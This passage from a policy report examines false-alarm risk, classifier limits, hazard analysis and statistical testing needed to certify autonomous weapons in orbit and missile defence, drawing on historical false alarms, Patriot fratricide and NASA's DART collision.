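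The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation. No state is known to have destroyed another's satellite, so the rate cannot be estimated from past events. If one approach in 100 were hostile, a single alarm would mean an attack half the time. That rate might be a fair assumption in a war. In a crisis, though, a frightened commander may adopt it without any new evidence from orbit, and the same alarm will then seem 50 times as likely to mean an attack. A standard should state the base rate for each alert level in advance and specify who may change it.

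### Four historical cases

On 23 May 1967, interference disrupted the radars at all three sites of the US Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Alaska, Greenland and England, according to the American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war*. NORAD had declared a major upgrade of the system fully operational eight days earlier. The interference looked like jamming, and commanders at the time regarded full-scale jamming of warning sensors as a potential act of war. The cause was a record solar radio burst, which affected all three sites at once because the Sun was in view of each of them late that day.

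Observations of the Sun, a different kind of evidence, stopped the error. The Air Force had started a solar forecasting centre in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and by 1967 it operated around the clock inside NORAD's complex. Its staff used these observations to persuade senior officers that the Sun was the likely cause, and bombers that were ready to take off stayed on the ground. Knipp and colleagues point out that a launch would have been hard to reverse, since the solar activity also disrupted the radio links for recalling aircraft. Their account of the decision relies partly on the memories of people who were there, several of them co-authors, because official documents are vague about it. The technical problem persisted after the Cold War. In July 2002, after another solar flare, a NORAD radar site reported "multiple inbounds" that did not exist.

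On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite designed to detect the heat of American missiles falsely reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but near the equinox the Sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up in a way that allowed this reflection. Because all five reports came from the same satellite and were subject to the same weakness, the later reports did not independently confirm the first.

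Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to validate the warnings, reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, which had recently entered service, and ground radars showed nothing unusual in the following minutes. Petrov was right, but his argument concerned American intentions and would have failed against a deliberately small strike. The radars were a better safeguard because cloud reflections could not fool them. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in geostationary orbit to watch the same missile fields from another direction, so that a reflection could not affect both views.

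On 25 January 1995, officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station detected what looked like a four-stage missile off Norway. Its altitude and distance resembled those of an American Trident II, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The object was a research rocket on its way to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow a month before, but apparently either the message never reached the radar crew or nobody noticed that this rocket was much larger than the hundreds previously launched from the same range.

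Petrov's reasoning would have been less reassuring here, because Russian planners feared that a single missile might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack. The trajectory ruled out an attack within minutes, because the rocket was heading away from Russia.

Experts still disagree about how dangerous those minutes were. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects accounts ranging from a former CIA official's "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" to a rating of "3 out of 10" by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached President Yeltsin that day and says that Russia's system was not designed to launch in response to one missile. His view seems more convincing because it relies on how the system worked and on people who knew it. If he is right, the rule that one missile could not trigger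 a launch was itself a safeguard.

During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, Fox News reported. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar.

The Tornado's radio identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that its crew could not see. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, the criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the battery was operating in autonomous mode because its communications suite had not yet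 arrived from the United States. It communicated with its headquarters and other units through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The Patriot crew followed their rules for self-defence and fired. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working identification.

The operators were poorly prepared to catch the mistake. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined. MIT Technology Review reported that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews learned to trust it. According to SpaceNews, a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy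 and criticised the inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, which might have supplied the missing independent evidence.

The Patriot's record is also the best real example of the base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, with some 60 Patriot units deployed, so the units may have had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Two fatal mistakes would be a tiny fraction of those chances, but they made up 18 percent of all Patriot engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Because a programme could make the same record look excellent by reporting only errors per object observed, reviewers should ask what share of the objects a system fires at are friendly or harmless.

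### Telling a civil launch from a missile

In 1967, 1983 and 1995, people could wait minutes or longer for better evidence. A boost-phase interceptor may have to fire 45 seconds after a rocket launches, before a ground radar could check a satellite's warning or the trajectory could show where the rocket was going.

During the first minute of flight, a satellite launcher and a long-range missile look much the same. Both rise almost vertically and tip over gradually. Their final speeds are fairly close, at roughly seven kilometres a second for an intercontinental missile and nearly eight for a satellite in low orbit. Where the rocket ends up depends on when its engines stop, which no sensor can observe in advance. Their exhaust may also be identical. The American Minotaur I, for example, carries satellites on lower stages from retired Minuteman missiles.

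A rocket's launch site and direction help distinguish a missile from a satellite launcher. A launch from a field of missile silos is far more suspicious than one from a commercial pad, but Vandenberg in California and Plesetsk in Russia have hosted both satellite launches and missile tests. North Korea has sent its recent satellite launchers south, while a missile aimed at the continental United States would head north. However, the rocket may have only just begun turning onto its course when the interceptor has to launch. A launch notice is useful if it reaches the right people, though an attacker could issue a false one.

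Two infrared satellites viewing from different angles can rule out a reflection like the one that caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983. But adding satellites would not show whether a rocket carries a warhead or a weather satellite, because infrared sensors detect only the rocket's heat. Software could also correctly identify a missile and still mistake a test for an attack.

The base rate of attacks is lower here than in the approach example. States and companies send more than 200 rockets into orbit each year, and nobody has ever fired an intercontinental missile at another country. If an interceptor system watched 250 civil launches a year and misjudged one in 1,000, it would fire at a civil rocket about once every four years. An accuracy of 99.9 percent would be remarkable for a classifier, but firing at civil rockets that often would be a diplomatic disaster.

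The number of launches may be the most useful evidence available that early. If independent sensors count ten rockets rising together from known missile fields, the rockets are very unlikely to be carrying satellites. Automatic fire is therefore easier to justify against a salvo than against a single missile. But a boost-phase defence is least able to stop a salvo. A system small enough to afford is useful mainly against one or two missiles, and the risk of hitting a civil rocket is greatest when so few are launched. A cautious government could limit automatic fire to launches that come from listed missile sites, follow a threatening heading and have no credible advance notice. It would have to accept that a single missile disguised as a space launch might get through the first layer of defence.

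### Machine classification of space objects

Developers hope that machine learning will extract more information from the same few seconds or minutes of data. Results in recent public research are encouraging for familiar types of objects but much less so for unfamiliar ones. Armed forces may have better classifiers, but they don't publish the results.

Kyselica and colleagues tested whether software could use light curves to distinguish six types of spent rocket stage. They trained five models on 5,676 samples and tested them on 1,404 others. The best model, adapted from software for studying stars, was right 72.5 percent of the time. The test samples came from separate recordings, but often of rocket stages that also appeared in the training data. Fourteen Chinese CZ-3B stages supplied more than 60 percent of the recordings of that type, so a model may have learned to recognise individual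 stages. The researchers considered keeping some stages out of the training data, but had too few for a reliable test.

They also retrained an earlier published model on their data. Its score for recognising Delta 4 stages fell from 0.81 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the original study used equal numbers of each type. The drop is still a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure from a single dataset.

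A weapon's classifier has to deal with objects missing from its training data, since a new attacker would be one of them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2025 survey, explains that an ordinary classifier must assign every input to a class it has learned. An unknown craft with a gripping arm might therefore be classified as a rocket stage. "Open-set" methods can also reject an input. One of them, OpenMax, measures how far the pattern of activity inside a neural network lies from the patterns of known classes. The survey notes that the range of possible unknowns is too large to cover easily.

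Debris poses a similar problem. *Supervised Classification of LEO Debris Families Using Multi-Set Proper Elements* (2025) uses orbits to sort fragments by the break-up that produced them. It reports that its networks can still underperform, and that classification may be needed precisely when unknown objects differ from the known population.

The most informative test of an unfamiliar source used radio. For *IriSig-Spoof*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 5.17 million messages from the 66 Iridium telephone satellites over 32 days, from a rooftop in Xi'an, China. They trained a neural network on the first seven days to recognise each satellite by flaws in its transmitter, then tested it on the remaining 25 days without retraining. When the signals were suitably prepared, it averaged 97.75 percent accuracy, with little variation from day to day.

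They then trained the system on genuine signals only and exposed it to a ground transmitter imitating Iridium. At one setting, it rejected about 86 percent of the false signals but also 5 percent of the genuine ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught only 52 to 59 percent of the false signals, with the lowest rates outdoors. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds that a signal is false by about 16 at the first setting and by 52 to 59 at the second, compared with 99 for the imaginary sensor in the approach example.

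Guo and colleagues also trained detectors on examples of false signals from one or two indoor settings. The detectors were nearly perfect in those settings, but in some new ones they did worse than chance, ranking genuine signals as more suspicious than false ones. They had probably learned to recognize the room's echoes instead of the transmitter. The study used one main receiver and one false transmitter, which was on the ground, so it shows how the system handles an impostor but not how it handles a new satellite.

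*Detecting Satellites in Radio-Frequency Data via Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) addresses a simpler task, detecting satellites at all. Its method grouped radio recordings by similarity, and an expert then labelled the groups that looked like Starlink. It found 44 of the 57 Starlink satellites that the catalogue placed overhead during the period used for training. Several other detections contained clear satellite signals but matched no Starlink satellite in the catalogue. Either the catalogue or the label may have been wrong. A weapon that treated every unmatched signal as suspicious would have gone on alert over what was probably routine traffic.

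Deliberate deception is an even harder problem. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega note that changing an image in ways too small for a person to see can make a well-trained classifier misclassify it, and that an adversary could use such changes to set off a false alarm. If several classifiers learned from the same data, the same technique might fool all of them, and the adversary could choose when to use it.

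A standard should require that the software be able to answer "unknown", and an unknown object should trigger closer observation instead of force. When a contractor claims an accuracy figure, the reviewer should ask whether the test objects were absent from the training data and how many harmless objects the software flagged as threats.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

The threshold for acting depends on the loss from failing to stop an attack (L) and the loss from acting against something harmless (F). If the probability of an attack is p, and the action would stop it, acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F. The minimum probability is therefore F ÷ (F + L).

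The table applies this to a satellite that another object is approaching. The relative costs are again illustrative, and a government would have to choose its own. The last column uses the sensors from the earlier example.

| Action | Cost of a mistake, compared with losing the satellite | Minimum probability of an attack | Alarms needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evade | One thousandth | 0.1% | One |
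| Jam | One tenth | 9% | Two, independent |
| Damage | The same | 50% | Three, independent |
| Destroy | Ten times | 91% | Three, with a shared error in fewer than one harmless approach in 115,000 |

The more harm a mistaken action would do, the stronger the evidence must be. Evading on one alarm looks sensible here, though 99 out of 100 such manoeuvres would be unnecessary. Each manoeuvre uses fuel, so the threshold for evading should rise as the tank empties. To justify destruction, the designer must require enough alarms and also show that no common cause triggers false alarms from all the sensors more than once in 115,000 harmless approaches. The second requirement is harder to meet, and it is unclear where the data would come from.

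Strict standards let some attacks through. If all three sensors must agree, the defence misses about 3 attacks in 100, and an enemy who blinds one sensor can defeat it every time. If any two are enough, it misses only 3 in 10,000, but three out of four alarms are false. That false-alarm rate might be acceptable if the response is to jam the target, but it would be reckless if the response is to destroy it. Operators also stop believing a system that often raises false alarms, so they may miss real attacks that it detects.

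The calculation is much less helpful for missiles. If missing an attack means losing a city, even a small probability of attack seems to justify firing. But an interceptor fired by mistake over Russia or China could start a nuclear war, which would destroy more than one city. The threshold then depends mostly on how those governments would react, and nobody can measure that. A later layer of defence makes it somewhat easier to justify holding fire, because the loss is no longer certain.

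CSIS's *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space* applies a similar ranking to authority. It suggests letting tactical commanders at the lowest possible level use reversible weapons, while a more senior commander keeps control of irreversible ones. This is sensible because a senior commander can weigh the risk of escalation and may have other evidence. But a general who sees only the same three alarms, with their shared cause of error, still faces about even odds.

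## Testing and certifying the system

An escort satellite that may destroy other spacecraft needs sensors that raise a false alarm together in fewer than one in 115,000 harmless approaches. Someone has to demonstrate that the sensors meet this limit or acknowledge that it cannot be demonstrated. Engineers usually start by listing what could go wrong, then run the software in simulation, connect it to real hardware on the ground and then try it in orbit. People outside the programme examine the results. The last step is certification, a formal finding by a responsible authority that the system meets stated requirements for a stated use.

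### Hazard analysis

American weapons programmes analyse hazards under the military standard MIL-STD-882E, set out in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Directive 3000.09 applies the standard to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from the senior review. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), adds a first set of changes to the 2012 text, so a programme should check the 2012 tables against those changes before relying on them.

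Analysts give each hazard a severity and a probability. A hazard belongs in a severity class if it could cause any one of the harms listed in that class's row of the table.

| Severity | Harm to people | Loss of money | Harm to the environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Significant and irreversible |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million | Significant but reversible |
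| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million | Moderate and reversible |
| Negligible | Injury with no lost working day | Under $100,000 | Minimal |

Probability ratings run from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Hazards that designers have removed are rated "eliminated". Severity and probability together determine the level of risk. A catastrophic hazard counts as high risk if it is likely to occur at some time in the system's life, and still counts as medium risk if it is improbable.

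If an escort wrongly destroyed a large commercial satellite, the financial loss alone would rate as catastrophic. If a jammer silenced a missile-warning satellite for ten minutes, it would injure nobody, break nothing and leave no debris, so an analyst could rate the hazard as negligible. But a foreign government could mistake the silence for the start of a nuclear attack, and the table has no entry for that. A programme may use its own definitions if its service formally approves them, and any programme that builds weapons for orbit should add a definition that covers escalation.

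The standard also ranks the remedies, starting with a design that eliminates the hazard. For example, an escort that jams instead of firing projectiles cannot create debris. Next come design changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, then engineered safety features, then warning devices. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Having an operator watch the system is therefore a weak safeguard against shooting the wrong satellite.

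Analysts assess software separately because, according to the standard, its probability of failure cannot be estimated from past data. They instead consider how much control the software has over the hazard.

| Category | Software's control | Example on an escort | Checks for a catastrophic hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Acts, and nothing else can reliably step in | Fires as soon as it identifies an attacker | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
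| 2 | Acts, but an independent mechanism has time to intervene | Fires after a pause in which a separate computer can block it | The same |
| 3 | Issues a command that something else must complete, with redundant protection | Asks to fire, and a separate lock must release the weapon | As above, without analysis of the code |
| 4 | Informs decisions, but no one has to act on it to avoid an accident | Compiles a list of nearby objects for planners | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
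| 5 | None | Compresses archived pictures | None |

The standard calls category 1 "autonomous" and category 2 "semi-autonomous", which can mislead anyone who knows the directive. An escort that chooses its own targets is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but might belong in category 2 if an independent mechanism can stop it in time. A weapon that is semi-autonomous under the directive could belong in category 1 if its steering software might make it ram a satellite before anything could intervene.

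The standard allows a programme to launch a weapon without completing the checks, provided someone formally accepts the risk. If the most critical software has not been fully checked, the programme's manager must record a high risk and either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the future users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

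Analysts often draw a fault tree, which works down from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to a briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, analysts typically set the probability of software failure to 1. This pessimistic assumption is useful because it shows how safe the system would be if the software offered no protection. Suppose a wrongful shot can happen only if the escort's software makes a mistake and a separate lock fails, and the lock fails once in 10,000 demands. With software failure set to 1, the probability of a wrongful shot is one in 10,000 per demand, and the lock provides all of the protection.

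The standard is poorly suited to machine-learned software. A neural network's code is mostly multiplications, and an inspector could read every line without learning what the network will treat as an attacker, because that depends on the numbers it acquired in training. A 2023 NDIA briefing noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. By 2024 a working group had counted 62 gaps in it, according to another NDIA briefing, and the Air Force planned to publish a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the reviewers recommended one. A supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued in May still cites the old edition.

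### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a weapon makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction p of trials, and that each trial is independent of the others. It will pass n trials without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given failure rate at 95 percent confidence, engineers need so many trials that a weapon that bad would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

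For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995. For 1 in 10,000, it is 29,956. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a good approximation. Greater confidence requires a larger n. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) gives multipliers ranging from 2.99 for 95 percent confidence to 9.21 for 99.99 percent.

A few failures do not make the claim impossible, but they raise the number of trials.

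| Failures seen | Trials to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Trials to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| One | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| Two | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The lower rows apply only if engineers do not change the software after a failure. In practice they will want to fix it, and the count of trials then starts again because the earlier trials tested a different program.

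Hardware engineers often use far fewer test runs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 can be enough to show 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. The formula above gives 22, so the lower number must depend on further assumptions about the product. Those may be reasonable for a bearing, because engineers understand how bearings wear, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a classifier fails when it encounters an unfamiliar spacecraft.

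The trials must also be representative and independent. If a team repeats 30 recorded approaches a hundred times each, and the software responds identically every time, it has run 30 trials, not 3,000. Passing them all shows only that the failure rate is below about one in ten. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a cautious model of self-driving cars in which, surprisingly, seeing some failures can allow confidence in the car to approach certainty eventually, though it takes more testing, especially if the failures come in a row. A likely explanation is that an occasional failure shows that the tests could produce different results, whereas an unbroken run of successes may mean only that they were all alike.

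The strictest safety targets would take too long to verify by testing. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) points out that, for cars, showing fewer than one death in a billion hours of operation takes several billion hours of testing. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. They also rejected the idea that several teams could each write a version of the software and multiply the failure rates together, because separately written versions cannot be assumed to fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 trials and share a tenth of those failures, both fail together about once in 10,000 trials, rather than the once in a million that independence would imply. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing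 Software Reliability*, similarly calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

Assessors can add other evidence to the trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts with a prior confidence, based on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults, and updates it as the system operates. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that an escort fails once in 10,000 trials, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 1,000. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the assessor can be 96 percent sure. But if the alternative is a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, the same trials raise confidence only to 91 percent, because a system with either failure rate would probably pass them. The result depends mostly on the prior confidence, which would be close to a guess because there is no record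 of comparable weapons in orbit.

### Trials in orbit

An escort that practised one approach a day would need eight years to complete 3,000 and 82 years to complete 30,000. Each approach also uses fuel. Demonstrating the limit of one shared false alarm in 115,000 would take about 345,000 harmless approaches with no shared false alarm. Each trial of a space-based interceptor uses up the interceptor. At the unit costs in the American Physical Society's study, 3,000 shots would cost roughly $60 billion to $100 billion, excluding the target missiles.

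Some representative trials need no dedicated launches. A boost-phase system could monitor every civil launch with its weapons disconnected and record whether it would have fired. At 250 launches a year, it would take 12 years to show that the system misjudges fewer than one in 1,000. These trials would measure only false alarms, not whether the system would recognise a real attack.

The Space Force has begun to acquire spacecraft for training in orbit. On 12 February 2026 it launched a prototype manoeuvrable satellite for offensive and defensive training, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Orbital Warfare Delta Testing Maneuverable Satellite* (2026). Space Delta 9, the service's orbital warfare unit, will operate it. Lt. Gen. Gregory Gagnon compared flying existing satellites to flying a Boeing 737, and flying the new one to flying a military aircraft. He would not name the satellite or its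 maker. He said that different spacecraft "handle differently" and need different procedures. These differences are good for training, but results from one craft may not carry over to another.

A second exercise, Victus Haze, involved two companies' satellites in low orbit. *Space Force Names 9 New Acquisition Execs* (Albon, 2026) reports that Rocket Lab launched its Puma satellite on 19 June, less than 17 hours after receiving the order. True Anomaly's Jackal then flew around Puma several times and photographed it, completing the task 61 hours into a 72-hour limit. The Space Force plans to use both satellites for live training in proximity operations.

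These flights are valuable because real sunlight, sensors and delays are hard to imitate, but they provide little evidence about how a weapon would perform. The claims of success come mainly from the companies, which hope for production contracts. Puma acted as a "noncooperative" target, but both satellites belonged to the same American exercise, so Jackal did not have to decide whether an unknown satellite was hostile. A handful of flights can reveal a serious design fault, but that is too few to show that faults are rare.

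Programmes can get more from each flight by recording all the sensor data, so that engineers can test later software on the same approach. They can also test an attack's guidance without creating debris by aiming at an empty point well away from the target and measuring the miss distance, though this leaves the final contact untested.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can run 30,000 approaches in the time that a satellite needs for one. It can also simulate events that nobody would stage in orbit, such as a thruster sticking beside a missile-warning satellite. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the real flight computer and sensors to the simulator, which feeds them measurements from a simulated orbit. These tests expose timing errors and faulty connections that software-only tests miss.

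Simulation also lets testers concentrate on dangerous cases. Suppose that one approach in 1,000 has the Sun directly behind the other craft, and that the escort's software might fail only in this condition. If the software passes 3,000 simulated approaches of this kind, it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such approaches, or fewer than one in a million approaches overall. Showing this with random tests would take three million runs. The shortcut is valid if the Sun is in that position as rarely as the engineers think and no other condition is dangerous.

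But these statistics apply only to the simulated world. If engineers have compared the simulator with 60 real manoeuvres and found no disagreement, they can be 95 percent confident only that it disagrees with reality less than about 5 percent of the time. A million more simulated runs would not improve that. Some disagreements will be harmless, so the weapon's failure rate may be much lower than 5 percent, but engineers cannot prove this with the simulator. A mistake in the model of a sensor is repeated in every run, just as cloud reflections caused five false alarms from the same Soviet satellite in one night.

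### The DART collision

In 2005, NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) spacecraft was meant to find an old military satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre close to it without help from the ground, but it hit the satellite. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision through a series of undramatic faults.

DART estimated its own position and speed and continually compared the estimate with its sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. Each restart therefore introduced a new error, the estimate drifted from the measurements again, and the software restarted about every three minutes throughout the mission.

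One setting, the gain, determined how much weight the software gave to measurements relative to its own estimate. Engineers had lowered it late in development, so the software relied too heavily on an estimate that was wrong. The investigators showed that the original setting would have ended the cycle of restarts. During the flight, DART kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that did not exist. Operators on the ground could see it burning too much fuel, but its designers had given it no way to receive commands.

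To switch on a sensor's distance measurements, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than two metres, so it could measure the direction of its target precisely but not the distance. The collision-avoidance system started 83 seconds before impact but did not prevent the collision, because it used the same faulty navigation data. At the moment of collision, DART was moving towards MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

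MUBLCOM survived the gentle impact and resumed operating. DART had cost $110 million and met none of its 14 objectives for close manoeuvres. According to SpaceNews, Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, said there was "not one single cause". Removing any one of the faults would have prevented the accident.

Testing should have caught several of these faults. The simulator assumed that the receiver measured speed perfectly, and would have made the same assumption in all of thirty thousand simulated approaches. Most of the team thought that the software did not use this measurement at all, so nobody corrected the receiver's known error or copied it into the simulation. The written requirement was that the software tolerate errors of up to two metres a second, and the real error was less than half that. A test with the largest permitted error would have exposed the problem.

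After finishing most of the hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers found that the simulator was missing a unit conversion. Correcting it changed the simulated results, so they lowered the gain setting. Because the launch date was close, they did not test the new value with the flight hardware and software. NASA concluded that adequate testing would have revealed the fault, and blamed schedule pressure.

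DART's analysts had also considered what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it kept working with small errors. Project managers had excluded examining raw test data from the duties of the government team that monitored the contractor. The investigators recommended that NASA check simulators as rigorously as flight software, and that future spacecraft of this kind carry collision sensors independent of their main navigation. An escort satellite needs these safeguards even more than DART did, because it would carry a weapon and share its orbit with satellites whose owners had not agreed to the risk.

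### Rockets that destroy themselves

The autonomous flight safety system is the closest working precedent for software that uses force without a human command. Launch ranges have long required rockets to carry explosives or engine cut-offs so that a safety officer can end a flight that threatens people. With an autonomous system, a computer on the rocket makes that decision. SpaceX first carried such a system on Falcon 9 flights where it ran but could not end the flight, then relied on it for a launch from Florida in February 2017.

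The decision to end a flight follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. Before launch, engineers load boundaries that the rocket or its debris must not cross. Redundant computers, separate from the ones that steer, track the rocket using satellite navigation and motion sensors. They calculate where the wreckage would land if thrust stopped at that moment, and if that point crosses a boundary, they end the flight. If they lose track of the rocket and don't regain it within the time it would need to reach somewhere dangerous, they also end the flight.

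People independent of the developers check the software, and the safety authority approves the boundaries for each launch. For the most dangerous flights, Federal Aviation Administration rules require a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating this through trials alone would take 3,000 launches without a failure, which nobody has done, so the rules accept a combination of redundant design, analysis and component testing. Regulators therefore already approve the automatic use of force based on engineering arguments, but the device is simple enough for those arguments to be convincing.

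In May 2017, safety officials in New Zealand destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron, a healthy rocket, because a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment had lost its tracking data. An onboard autonomous flight termination system would not have depended on that radio link, and Rocket Lab later adopted one. In April 2023, the autonomous system on SpaceX's first full Starship correctly ordered destruction and set off its charges, but the charges were inadequate and the vehicle held together for about 40 seconds more. The safety case therefore needs evidence both that the software makes the right decision and that the explosives can destroy the vehicle promptly.

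Much of this transfers well to a weapon in orbit, but the permission to use force without an order does not. A separate safety computer with its own sensors can enforce the boundaries of an escort's patrol, and authorities can approve those boundaries for each mission. Developers can run the weapon's targeting software in shadow mode for months before giving it control.

A rocket's safety system must measure its own vehicle's position, which it can do in several independent ways, while a weapon must predict what someone else's vehicle is about to do. Engineers know in advance where the cities are, but they cannot map hostile intent in the same way. The safe response to ambiguous data is also different. Destroying a rocket protects the public, though the owner loses it. An escort must instead hold fire, because firing may destroy a stranger's satellite. An enemy who knew this rule could exploit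 it by keeping the escort's data ambiguous.

The precedent of flight safety systems is strongest for missile defence, where the system also predicts a landing point. But a missile defence system must do this for a foreign rocket whose engines may stop at any time, without a flight plan from the rocket's builder. Supporters of automatic fire who cite flight safety systems are right that regulators have trusted machines with explosives, but those machines had a much easier decision to make.

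### Radiation and unfamiliar conditions

Learned software adds faults that ordinary tests on the ground miss. In orbit, a charged particle hitting a memory chip can turn a 0 into a 1. A neural network stores what it has learned as millions of numbers, called weights. The effect of an error in a weight depends on which bit changes. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, which has no visible effect. Flipping the most sensitive bit turns the same weight into about 170 trillion trillion trillion, which can ruin every later decision until someone reloads the network.

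Designers can use memory that corrects single errors, reload the weights regularly from a protected copy, or store them as 8-bit integers so that a flipped bit cannot produce a huge value. They can also run the network on three computers and use the majority output. This protects against radiation, because a particle is unlikely to strike all three in the same way, but it does not correct errors learned in training, because all three computers run the same network and will make the same error.

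Testers expose chips to particle beams on the ground to learn how often the chips fail. They can also flip bits in a simulator and observe how the weapon responds. The important result is the share of flips that cause a wrong action without triggering an alarm. A network that crashes is safer than one that keeps running and misidentifies a weather satellite as an attacker. A test of pointing control, like the Air Force Research Laboratory's CubeSat flight, gives little information about this risk, because a wrong pointing command and a wrong target have very different consequences.

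Unfamiliar conditions are harder to list. An escort's image of another craft depends on the craft's distance, rotation and surface, the angle of the Sun, the background and other conditions. Ten such conditions with five settings each make almost ten million combinations. Testers can cover every pair of settings in a few dozen well-chosen runs and find many faults. But those runs are not a random sample of what the escort will meet, so testers can't use them to estimate its failure rate. A programme also needs tests that do sample those conditions randomly, and it should report the two sets of results separately.

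The certificate also needs to state the conditions that the tests covered. If engineers tested the network only on craft that rotate less than once a minute, the certificate should exclude faster ones, and the escort should treat them as unknown. Published classifiers of space objects have shown that good accuracy on familiar spacecraft is weak evidence of good accuracy on a new one. An enemy will look for cases that the tests did not cover.

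### Independent testing and the cuts of 2025

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests against an enemy that adapts, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. It gives a large role in this testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports on whether weapons work when troops use them. The Director's office oversees standards for realistic tests, decides what data each programme must collect afterwards, and approves the test plans of the largest programmes and any others on its list.

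In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The order halved the office's staff as the country began Golden Dome, its largest programme of weapons in orbit. CNN reported, citing unnamed officials, that the order came after the office had decided to oversee Golden Dome's testing, but the timing does not prove a motive.

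The office still exists because a statute created it, and the 2023 directive still assigns it the same duties. The services' own testers now do more of the work, and they have the skills but answer to the leaders who want the weapon. This is a serious weakness for an orbital weapon because secrecy excludes most other outside critics. A small office could still be useful if it concentrated on a few questions that programmes have reason to avoid, such as whether the test objects were new to the software. DART suggests that the office should also have the right to examine raw data and run its own tests.

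Written guidance on testing has increased, although the staff has shrunk. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, with a companion, Manual 5000.102, on checking the simulations that programmes offer as evidence. The White House's June 2026 memorandum also called for standard test methods. A programme should find out which of these applies before it designs its trials. None of them makes it easier to obtain 3,000 representative trials.

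### Certifying a stated use, and changing the software

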